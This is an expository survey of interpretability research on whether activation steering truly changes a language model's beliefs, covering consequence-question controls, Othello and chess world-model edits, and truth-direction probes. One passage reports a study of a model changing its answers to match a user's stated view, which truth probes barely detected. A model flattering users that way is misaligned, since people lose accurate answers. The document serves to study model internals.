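The last row shows why researchers need to measure coherence before intervening. The model was already off by 0.22 on negations before the edit, apparently because it never learned what "not" means, so the figure after the edit is little evidence of the edit's effect. The model was also very small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They edited weights instead of steering, so the 1% isn't an estimate of how often steered beliefs propagate, but the same scoring would work for steering.

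### When the vector carries the answer

A steered model can give the expected answer to a consequence question without inferring it from the steered belief. In the simplest case, the steering vector already contains the answer, as when a Rome vector directly makes the model more likely to output "Italy".

One control is to keep the vector and change the question. If the model is reasoning from the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the same vector should yield "Italy" for the country, "Italian" for the language and "the Tiber" for the river. Another control is to add the vector while asking about Tokyo Tower, at least if the vector is supposed to affect only the Eiffel Tower. Comparing the effect at different layers can also help rule out the possibility that the vector supplies the answer directly.

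Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran a particularly clean version of the first control in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed one part of the current state in the model's activations, without changing the written text, and checked which state the model predicted next. In two versions of the task with different rules, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank.

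To check that the edit supplied a state and not an answer, the researchers kept the edit the same and changed the next move. The model's predictions changed to match, giving the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative, by 57 percentage points in one version and 68 in the other.

They also took activations from another run in which the same state had led to a different next state. In the first version, the model followed the move it was given in 80% of cases and copied the other run's continuation in 20%. In the tower example, researchers could take the activation for Rome from a prompt that asks about language and insert it into one that asks about a river. If the model answers "the Tiber", it is using the city. If it answers "Italian", it is repeating what came next in the other prompt.

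However, steering can change a model's answers without recreating a state that the model would reach by itself. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) over examples of a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying in normal activations at the chosen layer and every later one. But they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference in activations, and steering at natural size had very little effect. Copying in the normal activation at only the chosen layer produced less than 2% of the effect of copying at all of these layers.

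Shih and colleagues chose these settings because steering worked well in them, so the figures don't show how common such oversized vectors are. They are still a good reason to report the size of a Rome vector alongside the natural difference between activations for the Eiffel Tower and for a landmark that is in Rome. An unusually large vector doesn't prove that propagation is fake, but it makes the controls more important.

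### When steering favours one label

Many consequence questions have yes-or-no answers, and a steering vector that makes "yes" more likely will pass every question whose answer should become yes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows that such a result can look convincing.

When asked whether one statement entails or contradicts another, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It was nearly perfect on valid inferences, such as from "Alice is a friend of Bob" to "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it identified none of the 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

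Yuan and Vlachos then made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Applying it only to the kinds of question the model had been getting wrong raised accuracy to 100% without causing errors on other kinds.

But successful answers to contradiction questions were nearly always "contradiction" and failed ones were "entailment", so the vector could be capturing only the difference between the labels and nothing about logic. To test this, Yuan and Vlachos applied it to 500 valid inferences from the rules the model had already mastered. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the steered model wrongly labelled 298 of the 500 as contradictions.

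Several further controls point the same way, though they differ in strength:

- **Token position.** The model reasons in writing before it gives a label. Adding the vector only at the label produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning produced none. This is the most direct evidence that the vector bypassed the reasoning.
- **Direct label boost.** Adding a constant to the score of the "contradiction" label gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests. This is less impressive than it looks, because the steered Llama model answered "contradiction" to every item on those tests, and anything else that did so would match it exactly.
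- **Early steering.** At layer 2, the vector improved accuracy by only 15.4 percentage points and turned 3,465 correct answers into wrong ones.
- **Shuffled examples.** A vector made after randomly relabelling the successes and failures also turned every answer into "contradiction", while random vectors of the same size did nothing. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge that this control is hard to interpret when success and label coincide so closely.

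The evidence on steering strength is conflicting. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes the contradictions without harming the valid inferences. But one of their tables lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. The fall to 40.4% is therefore solid evidence about steering at 1.5, but weaker steering may have done less harm.

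For a steered belief, the control questions need to share answers with the consequence questions. For example, "Is Tokyo Tower in Rome?" can reveal a preference for "yes", which asking for the capital of Australia can't. Researchers should also include equal numbers of questions whose answers should be "yes" and "no", so that a model that always gives the same answer gets half of them right.

### When the test questions helped to make the vector

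A third source of false passes is overlap between the questions used to make the vector and the questions used to test it. If training rewards the answer "Italy" whenever a prompt mentions the tower, then the vector learned to produce "Italy" on the test, and the model did not infer it from Rome. The same problem is harder to notice when researchers try many layers and strengths and report the combination with the best propagation rate.

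The control is to set some questions aside before making the vector, and to choose the layer and strength using other target propositions. Shih and colleagues, for example, chose their task, layer and strength on separate calibration data. The test questions should also differ from the training questions in more than wording. If training included questions about countries, the test should use other relations, such as rivers. Yuan and Vlachos used different names and relations in their training and test questions, but their vector still got a false pass because both sets had the same two labels.

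### False failures

Sometimes a model gets a consequence question wrong because it can't do the second step, even if the belief propagated. The question screens catch most cases where the model can't do this step without steering, but steering can also damage an ability that the unsteered model had. Researchers can check for this by asking which country the Colosseum is in while the Rome vector is active. If the model no longer answers "Italy", the steering has disrupted the step from Rome to its country, and a wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower doesn't show whether the belief propagated.

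The new question may also lack the steered tokens, as in the one about the restaurant Le Jules Verne. The control is to rewrite the question to name the tower, or to steer at every token position, and compare the results. Steering at every position is more likely to boost answers directly, so it also needs the controls for false passes.

The intervention may also come too late in the network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to get from the tower to Rome and from Rome to Italy. A vector added near the end may still change the city, which needs no further step, but the layers that look up a city's country may already have run. In one version of Shih and colleagues' task, a single attention connection at layer 22 carried the altered state towards the next prediction, and cutting it removed 94% of the edit's effect. An edit above that layer couldn't have used the connection.

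To test for this, researchers can repeat the steering at different layers. They can also replace the tower's activations with those for the Colosseum at the same layer. If the replacement changes the country at an early layer but not at the one chosen for steering, the chosen layer is probably too late. If the replacement fails at every layer, the problem may be the token position, or the model may spread the information over several layers.

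Hase and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on text by many authors may imitate different speakers in different contexts, so an intervention could change what one imagined speaker believes without affecting another. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking direct and consequence questions in the same format and with the same instructions, then repeating both kinds of question in a second format.

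### Setting a pass mark

There is no obvious propagation rate at which a changed answer becomes a changed belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Coherence and use matter most for scoring propagation, but all four come in degrees, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own.

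Coherence requires the beliefs to be consistent, or nearly so, and to stay the same when researchers rephrase a statement. The same method of reading beliefs should also work on logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". These conditions are hard to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier retested probes that detected true statements with over 80% accuracy on one dataset of common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

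This requirement makes the average propagation rate incomplete, because very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose each target proposition has five consequence questions and the rate is 55%. If successes are independent, the model will answer all five correctly for only about 5% of targets. But the rate is also 55% if the model answers all five correctly for 55% of targets and none for the rest. The second pattern looks much more like steering that instills the belief for some targets and fails for others, so researchers should also report how often all of a target's consequences change together.

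Use means that the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending the umbrella and might suggest the newspaper. Researchers could likewise test the tower's location by asking the model which city's airport to fly to in order to see it. Failures on such questions are harder to interpret, because what a model writes depends on its other aims as well as its beliefs.

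Even coherent answers leave some doubt about what changed in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that properties other than truth, such as being something most Westerners believe, can satisfy coherence just as well. A steered model that is only playing along with a story in which the tower is in Rome might answer every consequence question correctly.

A strict threshold makes more sense for the control questions, because the unsteered model already answers those correctly. Yuan and Vlachos require at least 95% accuracy on rules that the model had mastered. For the consequence questions, the unsteered model's consistency about true facts is a fairer target than 100%. If the unsteered model can usually infer a landmark's country from its city but often mishandles negations, and the steered model does the same with the steered belief, then that belief has propagated about as well as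 an ordinary one.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time. Li and colleagues found that this matters for steering, because two models can make the same prediction but differ greatly in how much new evidence would change it. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads after seeing either one head in two tosses or 20 in 40. One more head should raise that to 60% in the first case and only to about 51% in the second.

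Li and colleagues measured how firmly a model holds a belief about a coin by adding m new tosses and fitting the model's prediction to the share of heads in the old evidence (slope a) and in the new tosses (slope S). The old belief then counts as much as m × a/S new tosses. For an ideal reasoner, 64 earlier tosses count as much as 64 new ones. Across nine models, they counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed the earlier tosses one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals.

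A steering vector could produce the same prediction as a list of coin tosses, but in two eight-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses undid its effect. A neutral passage of the same length didn't, so the new evidence was the cause, not the extra text. The effect lasted in one larger model with a different architecture. A steered fact might behave differently from a steered belief about coins. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence of mild evidence that the tower is in Paris, with a neutral sentence as the control, and then repeating the direct and consequence questions.

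## Board-game models, where every consequence can be computed

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal in any position. If researchers change one piece on the board that a model represents internally, they can therefore work out every change that should follow in its predicted moves. When a model is steered to believe that the Eiffel Tower is somewhere else, test questions cover only some of the consequences, and people can disagree about some of the answers.

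Most of this work uses Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules into three: players put discs only on empty squares, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and players move in turn. Trapped discs change colour, and a player with no legal move misses a turn.

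In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc, and the model was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still just 0.02%.

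Training on random moves makes the model easier to test. The moves in the training games are chosen regardless of quality, so the model learns to give every legal move about the same probability, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains. Its most probable moves are in effect the moves it treats as legal. A model trained on expert games would also give low probabilities to legal but bad moves.

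### Flipping a piece in the model's activations

To change the represented board, Li and colleagues first had to find it. For each square, they trained a small non-linear probe to read from the residual stream whether the square was black, white or empty. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information:

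1. Give the model a partial game, then pick a square and a new colour for the disc on it.
2. At layer 4 of 8, adjust the residual stream at the latest move until the probe reads the new colour. Each adjustment is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the residual-stream vector, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the step size.
3. Run the next layer, adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
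4. Compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

The prompt stays the same, so its moves still imply the original colour. In one example, the probe showed the original colour again at the layer right after the first adjustment, probably because that layer still had access to unaltered activations from earlier moves. The new colour lasted only after the researchers repeated the adjustment at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests this happens because several layers build the board and several also use it. If so, researchers can read the board at one layer but may have to change several to control it.

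Edits also failed when Li and colleagues adjusted only the deepest layers. The probe's output changed to the new colour, so a test that checked only the probe would have counted these edits as successes, but the model's predicted moves didn't change to match. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model having too little computation left to adapt.

### One small board, worked by hand

A 4×4 board is small enough to check by hand. Suppose Black has opened at a2, flipping the white disc at b2, and White moves next. We then change the model's activations so that they represent b2 as white again.

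```
     Original board        Altered board
     a  b  c  d            a  b  c  d
1    .  .  .  .       1    .  .  .  .
2    B  B  B  .       2    B  W  B  .
3    .  B  W  .       3    .  B  W  .
4    .  .  .  .       4    .  .  .  .
```

| White's move | Original board | Altered board | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | Legal | Illegal | It trapped the black disc at b2, which is now white |
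| a3 | Legal | Legal | It still traps b3 |
| c1 | Legal | Legal | It still traps c2 |
| b4 | Illegal | Legal | It now traps b3 against the white disc at b2 |
| d2 | Illegal | Legal | It now traps c2 against the white disc at b2 |

No other square is legal on either board. The altered board has four legal moves, so we take the model's four most probable moves and count as errors any illegal moves on that list and any legal moves missing from it. If the change had no effect on the model's predictions, the list might be a1, a3, c1 and b1. That would be four errors, because a1 and b1 are illegal and b4 and d2 are missing. If the list included b4 but still had a1 in place of d2, there would be two errors. If the predictions fully reflected the change, there would be none.

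This one score covers new consequences (b4 and d2), an old answer the model should drop (a1) and controls that should stay the same (a3 and c1). Making the token for b2, the flipped square, more probable wouldn't improve the score, because b2 is occupied on both boards. No legal game can reach the altered board, because Black's opening at a2 always flips b2.

### How often the predicted moves followed

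Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 boards reachable through legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. On the reachable boards, the unedited model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board, compared with 0.12 after the edit. On the unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The two lists always have the same length, so each illegal move on the model's list means that a legal one is missing, and a board with any error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable boards had an error. For the unreachable boards, the limit is 3%. The unreachable boards are stronger evidence because no training game could have shown the model which moves are legal on them. However, each flip changed the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average, so the test checks a small number of changes on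 each of many boards.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT with 99.6% accuracy when discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These labels suit a model that predicts moves for both players, since the same rules apply to each. Li and colleagues had used the labels black, white and empty. Their linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, so they concluded that the model stores the board non-linearly.

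Linear probes also made the intervention much simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer, which is ordinary steering. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" vector. Each row of the table gives the average number of errors per board over 1,000 boards.

| Study and edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
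| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, flip, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, flip, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flip | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The flips are a slightly better test than the erasures, even though the erasures score better. An erased square can become a legal move, so a vector that only made that square more probable could still improve the score.

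Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting it for one such disc, the same change as on the 4×4 board above, cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is clear but much less complete than that of steering the colour itself.

The second half of the game is harder to interpret because, from about move 30, the model often worked out all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules once most squares are full, since almost any empty square is then likely to be legal. But steering the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions. This shows that the represented board can determine the moves, though the model may also have another way of finding them.

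### Removing a chess piece

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tried a similar edit on models trained on 16 million human chess games. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with up to 99.6% accuracy. On each of 5,000 boards, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, leaving the written game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and counted how many were legal with the piece gone.

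| Model | Legal on the altered board, no edit | Legal on the altered board, with edit | Legal on the original board, with edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

This test is weaker than the Othello one because it doesn't check whether the model finds all the moves that become legal. The unedited model failed mostly by moving the missing piece, so a vector that only discouraged it from moving that piece could explain much of the improvement.

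The last column contains better evidence. Without the edit, almost all the models' moves were legal on the original board. After the edit, some weren't, because the models moved other pieces onto the square that was supposed to be empty. The difference between the last two columns implies that at least 6.6% of the larger model's moves, and 8.6% of the smaller one's, were legal only if the piece was gone, which wouldn't be explained by an edit that only discouraged moves by that piece.

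When Karvonen searched for a steering strength that worked on each move, the share of legal moves rose to about 98%. That is an upper limit, since he used the outcome to choose the strength. Deleting one pawn also had the side effect of making the probes' readings of the other pawns' positions less clear.

### Later support and challenges

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. Vectors from probes trained on ordinary Othello changed the model's predictions in the variant almost as well as vectors from probes trained on the variant. This test resembles the control of keeping the vector and changing the question, because the same change to the board has different consequences under different rules.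 The result would be hard to explain if the vectors directly encoded a list of moves. However, they steered all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained 24 chess models with different data and training objectives, then played them against opponents that chose legal moves designed to provoke an illegal reply. Against most of the models, at least one of these opponents succeeded in nearly every game. Yet in ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

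Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board that probes could read and the moves the models chose. The change in activations that would most improve the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the one that would most improve the move prediction. When another opponent chose moves to confuse the probe, the illegal moves that models trained on large datasets made in reply were mostly illegal on the probed board too, so the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule them out. They conclude that in most of their models the probed board plays no causal role in the prediction.

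But their probes read only the last layer, where a model has almost finished choosing its move. When Karvonen edited only layer 5 of his smaller, 8-layer model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing only layer 8 gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without any edit. The model's representation of the board could therefore determine the move in the middle layers and still be readable at the end, when it no longer affects the move. This would reconcile the two results about probes, but it wouldn't explain the illegal moves, which show that the models don't apply the rules reliably in unusual positions.

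Training data also matters. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. If a model doesn't treat identical boards as the same state, editing its representation of the board is unlikely to have consistent consequences. Karvonen suspected that the championship dataset was too small, and his chess models had about 120 times as many human games to learn from.

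### Why facts may behave differently

In Othello-GPT, a probe identified a state that governs the model's predictions. Changing that state with a single vector per layer produced nearly all the right consequences, even though the prompt contradicted the change. This is about as close to full propagation as a steering experiment can be expected to get. There are several reasons to doubt that steered facts will propagate as fully.

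The consequences tested in Othello take only one step, from the board to the legal moves, whereas the river question about the Eiffel Tower takes two. The Othello tests also stop at the next move and don't cover the replies the opponent would have afterwards, which would be closer to a multi-hop question.

The model also practiced that one step constantly. In twenty million games of up to 60 moves, it made roughly a billion predictions, and almost every one depended on the board. Ordinary text rarely requires a model to work out which river runs through a landmark's city. Karvonen likewise warns that chess is well defined and lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

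Perhaps the most important difference is that Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise the legal moves after each one, so training strongly favours computing them from a shared representation of the board. The facts about the Eiffel Tower are few enough to learn separately. A model could learn "The Eiffel Tower is in France" directly from text, without deriving it from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Steering the model's belief about the city might then leave its belief about the country unchanged.

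## Steering a statement's truth value and asking about its negation and entailments

In Othello-GPT, a single representation of the board largely determines which moves the model treats as legal. No comparable representation is known for facts about the world, but a language model's activations differ between true and false statements, and the difference is similar across many topics. Researchers can therefore try to steer a model to process "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as it would a true statement. If the model relies on the steered truth value when it judges other statements, it should then reject "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" and accept "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy".

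### Finding a truth direction

The simplest recipe comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. Record the residual stream at the end of many true and many false statements, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. Adding v once moves μ⁻ to μ⁺, so a multiplier of 1 is a natural steering strength.

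To find out where to add v, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the activation from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and measured how far the model moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The activations at the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt the model's answer. The activations at the statement's last word and full stop therefore probably encode its truth value, so Marks and Tegmark steered there.

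### How far steering moved the TRUE and FALSE labels

The main experiment used statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", again followed by "This statement is:". Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements steered towards truth, the effect size is

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled steered false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if D were −0.6 for false statements, +0.6 for true statements and +0.3 for steered false statements, the effect would be 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The calculation for true statements steered towards falsehood mirrors this one.

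| Statements used to make v | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City locations and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, especially since the vector was made from statements about cities and used to steer statements about Spanish vocabulary. The effects also depended on how the vector was made. Probes trained by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, sorted the Spanish statements about as accurately, but in the 13B model the direction from the city probe had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19.

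Marks and Tegmark made the vector in the last row from text that states no facts and ends in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. It worked nearly as well as the city vector for making the model treat false statements as true, and better in the 70B model. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements, so much of the false-to-true effect could come from making a statement look like plausible text. The likelihood vector did much worse at making the model treat true statements as false, particularly in the 70B model, so results in that direction are better evidence that steering affects truth rather than likelihood.

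Negated statements would separate truth from likelihood. "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" is false but ends in a likely word, and across such statements the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89. But Marks and Tegmark steered only affirmative statements. They also asked only about the steered statement itself, so their experiment shows that steering can flip the answer to a direct question but doesn't test whether the change carries over to the statement's consequences.

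### What the negation test should look like

Suppose p is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Researchers put p in the prompt, add the steering vector v at the end of p, and then have the model judge another statement. The table shows three possible effects of steering.

| Statement judged | Before steering | The belief changed | The model says TRUE to everything | Only p's own label changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
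| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Italy | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
| Tokyo Tower is in Madrid | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |

Steering that changes the model's belief coherently makes it accept p and reject not-p, whereas a bias toward answering "TRUE" raises the probability of that answer for both statements. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by asking about not-p, but not by asking the Italy question. They need probabilities as well as labels, because the unsteered model already accepts not-p and the bias would only make it more confident, leaving the label unchanged.

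To test whether p's new truth value propagates, researchers have to steer only at the tokens of p. If they leave the vector on while the model reads the negation, "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome", a working truth direction should make that statement look true too. They would then mistake the vector's direct effect for incoherence in the model.

### Why early directions failed on negated statements

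Many early probes couldn't even read negations. The probes whose accuracy Herrmann and Levinstein saw collapse on negated sentences included one trained only on affirmative statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions instead of one. They collected statements on six topics, such as city locations, chemical symbols and classes of animals, and added "not" to each. Then they approximated the activation at the end of each statement as

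a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P

where μ is the average for the topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

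It follows from the formula that the gap between true and false is

- 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements
- 2(t_G − t_P) for negated statements

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a direction close to t_G + t_P. Whether that direction also works on negations depends on the dot product of the true-false gaps for affirmative and negated statements, which is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe tends to classify negations correctly. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negations from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it labels true negations false and false ones true.

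All three cases seem to occur inside one model. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one that separates true from false negations of those statements. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and line up in still later ones.

What t_P represents is less certain. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true, so association would behave much like t_P. Steering with a vector made only from affirmative statements could then make "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" look true to the model and also make the Eiffel Tower and Rome look more closely associated.

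If the vector is made from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P terms should cancel in the difference in averages, leaving 2t_G. In Marks and Tegmark's table, adding negations to the city statements increased all four effects, and in the 70B model the effect on false statements rose from 0.58 to 0.81. Since the steered statements were affirmative, this suggests that t_G causes most of the steering effect. However, Bürger and colleagues didn't steer along either direction and left that to future work.

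Their evidence that t_G can be used to read truth is strong. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. On topics left out of training, t_P's AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

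More capable models may depend less on the polarity-sensitive direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about each of the same six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in that model's instruction-tuned version. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass by ranking negations in the right order only slightly more often than not, which would not make it reliable.

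A model can also represent the truth of a negation and still answer wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models with versions trained further to act as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements with at or near 100% accuracy in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. The further training corrected the answers. Laubrock copied activations between versions of a model and found that, from the middle layers on, the correction was located at the positions after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer.

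If a steered base model fails a negation test, the failure may therefore be weak evidence about its belief in p, unless tests have shown that the unsteered model can judge ordinary negations.

### Conjunction, disjunction and implication

Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true combinations of statements from false ones well. They tested sentences of the form "It is the case both that … and that …", along with "either … or" sentences. Adding combinations to the training data helped only marginally. The combinations also didn't reveal a third important direction, although they caution that other kinds of statement might.

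Bao and colleagues found the same transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, though it was weaker for "or" than for "and" on three topics. They suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret. To check the probes, they also trained some on a copy of the model with random weights. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model, so the truth direction wasn't an artifact of the probes.

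The main evidence on implication comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The logical statements include "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four, so a direction learned from facts about the world can be used to classify a valid rule of inference as true. However, a model could represent that rule as true and still fail to apply it, for example by not concluding that a tower in Rome is in Italy.

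Ying and colleagues collected cases where the model changed its answer to match one that a user had stated. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth detected these cases at close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so some direction works for both factual statements and these changed answers, but researchers wouldn't find it by training on plain factual statements alone. This is a problem for using a truth probe to check whether a steered model holds a belief or is only going along with it.

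Ying and colleagues also steered the model. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the direction shared by all kinds made performance slightly worse, which complicates the case for a general truth direction. They conclude that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce true answers.

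Marks and Tegmark got mixed results with broader directions. Adding negations to the city statements made steering more effective, but adding "x is smaller than y" to the "larger than" statements cut the effects in the 13B model from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, and barely changed them in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark also measured only how the model labelled a statement in its prompt as true or false. This labelling may well use a general truth value that the model doesn't need when it recalls a fact. If so, truth-value steering could pass tests that ask for TRUE or FALSE but fail when the model has to name the tower's country.

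### Does steering p change the answer about q?

In all of the results on logical forms so far, researchers find a direction on one type of statement and check whether it correctly classifies another type, without changing any statement's truth value. Showing propagation requires changing the truth value of p and seeing a change in the answer about a different statement, q, that p entails. A direction could classify both statements correctly even if the model never uses one to work out the other.

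Few studies test this directly. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, which used Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their prompts give a premise, such as a picture described as "Four children are playing in some water", and then a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". They moved the model's representation of the premise along a truth direction and used a probe to read where the hypothesis then fell along the same direction. They conclude that a premise influences the model's assessment of a hypothesis partly through the truth direction.

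This is evidence that a change to p can reach q inside the model, but it falls short of a propagation test. The outcome is a probe reading, and Laubrock's base models show that a probe can detect a truth value that doesn't affect the answer. The later tokens might also copy the added component from the premise, which would move the probe without any inference. The picture examples involve no conflict with stored knowledge, since the model has never seen the picture, whereas a model steered to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome has to override what it learned about the tower being in France.

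Schouten and colleagues also ask whether a model treats whatever the prompt asserts as true or relies on its own assessment of the premise. Truth-value steering targets the model's own assessment. If the model mostly accepts what the prompt asserts, stating that the tower is in Rome could produce "Italy" without steering, so the experiment needs a control that uses the same prompt without the vector.

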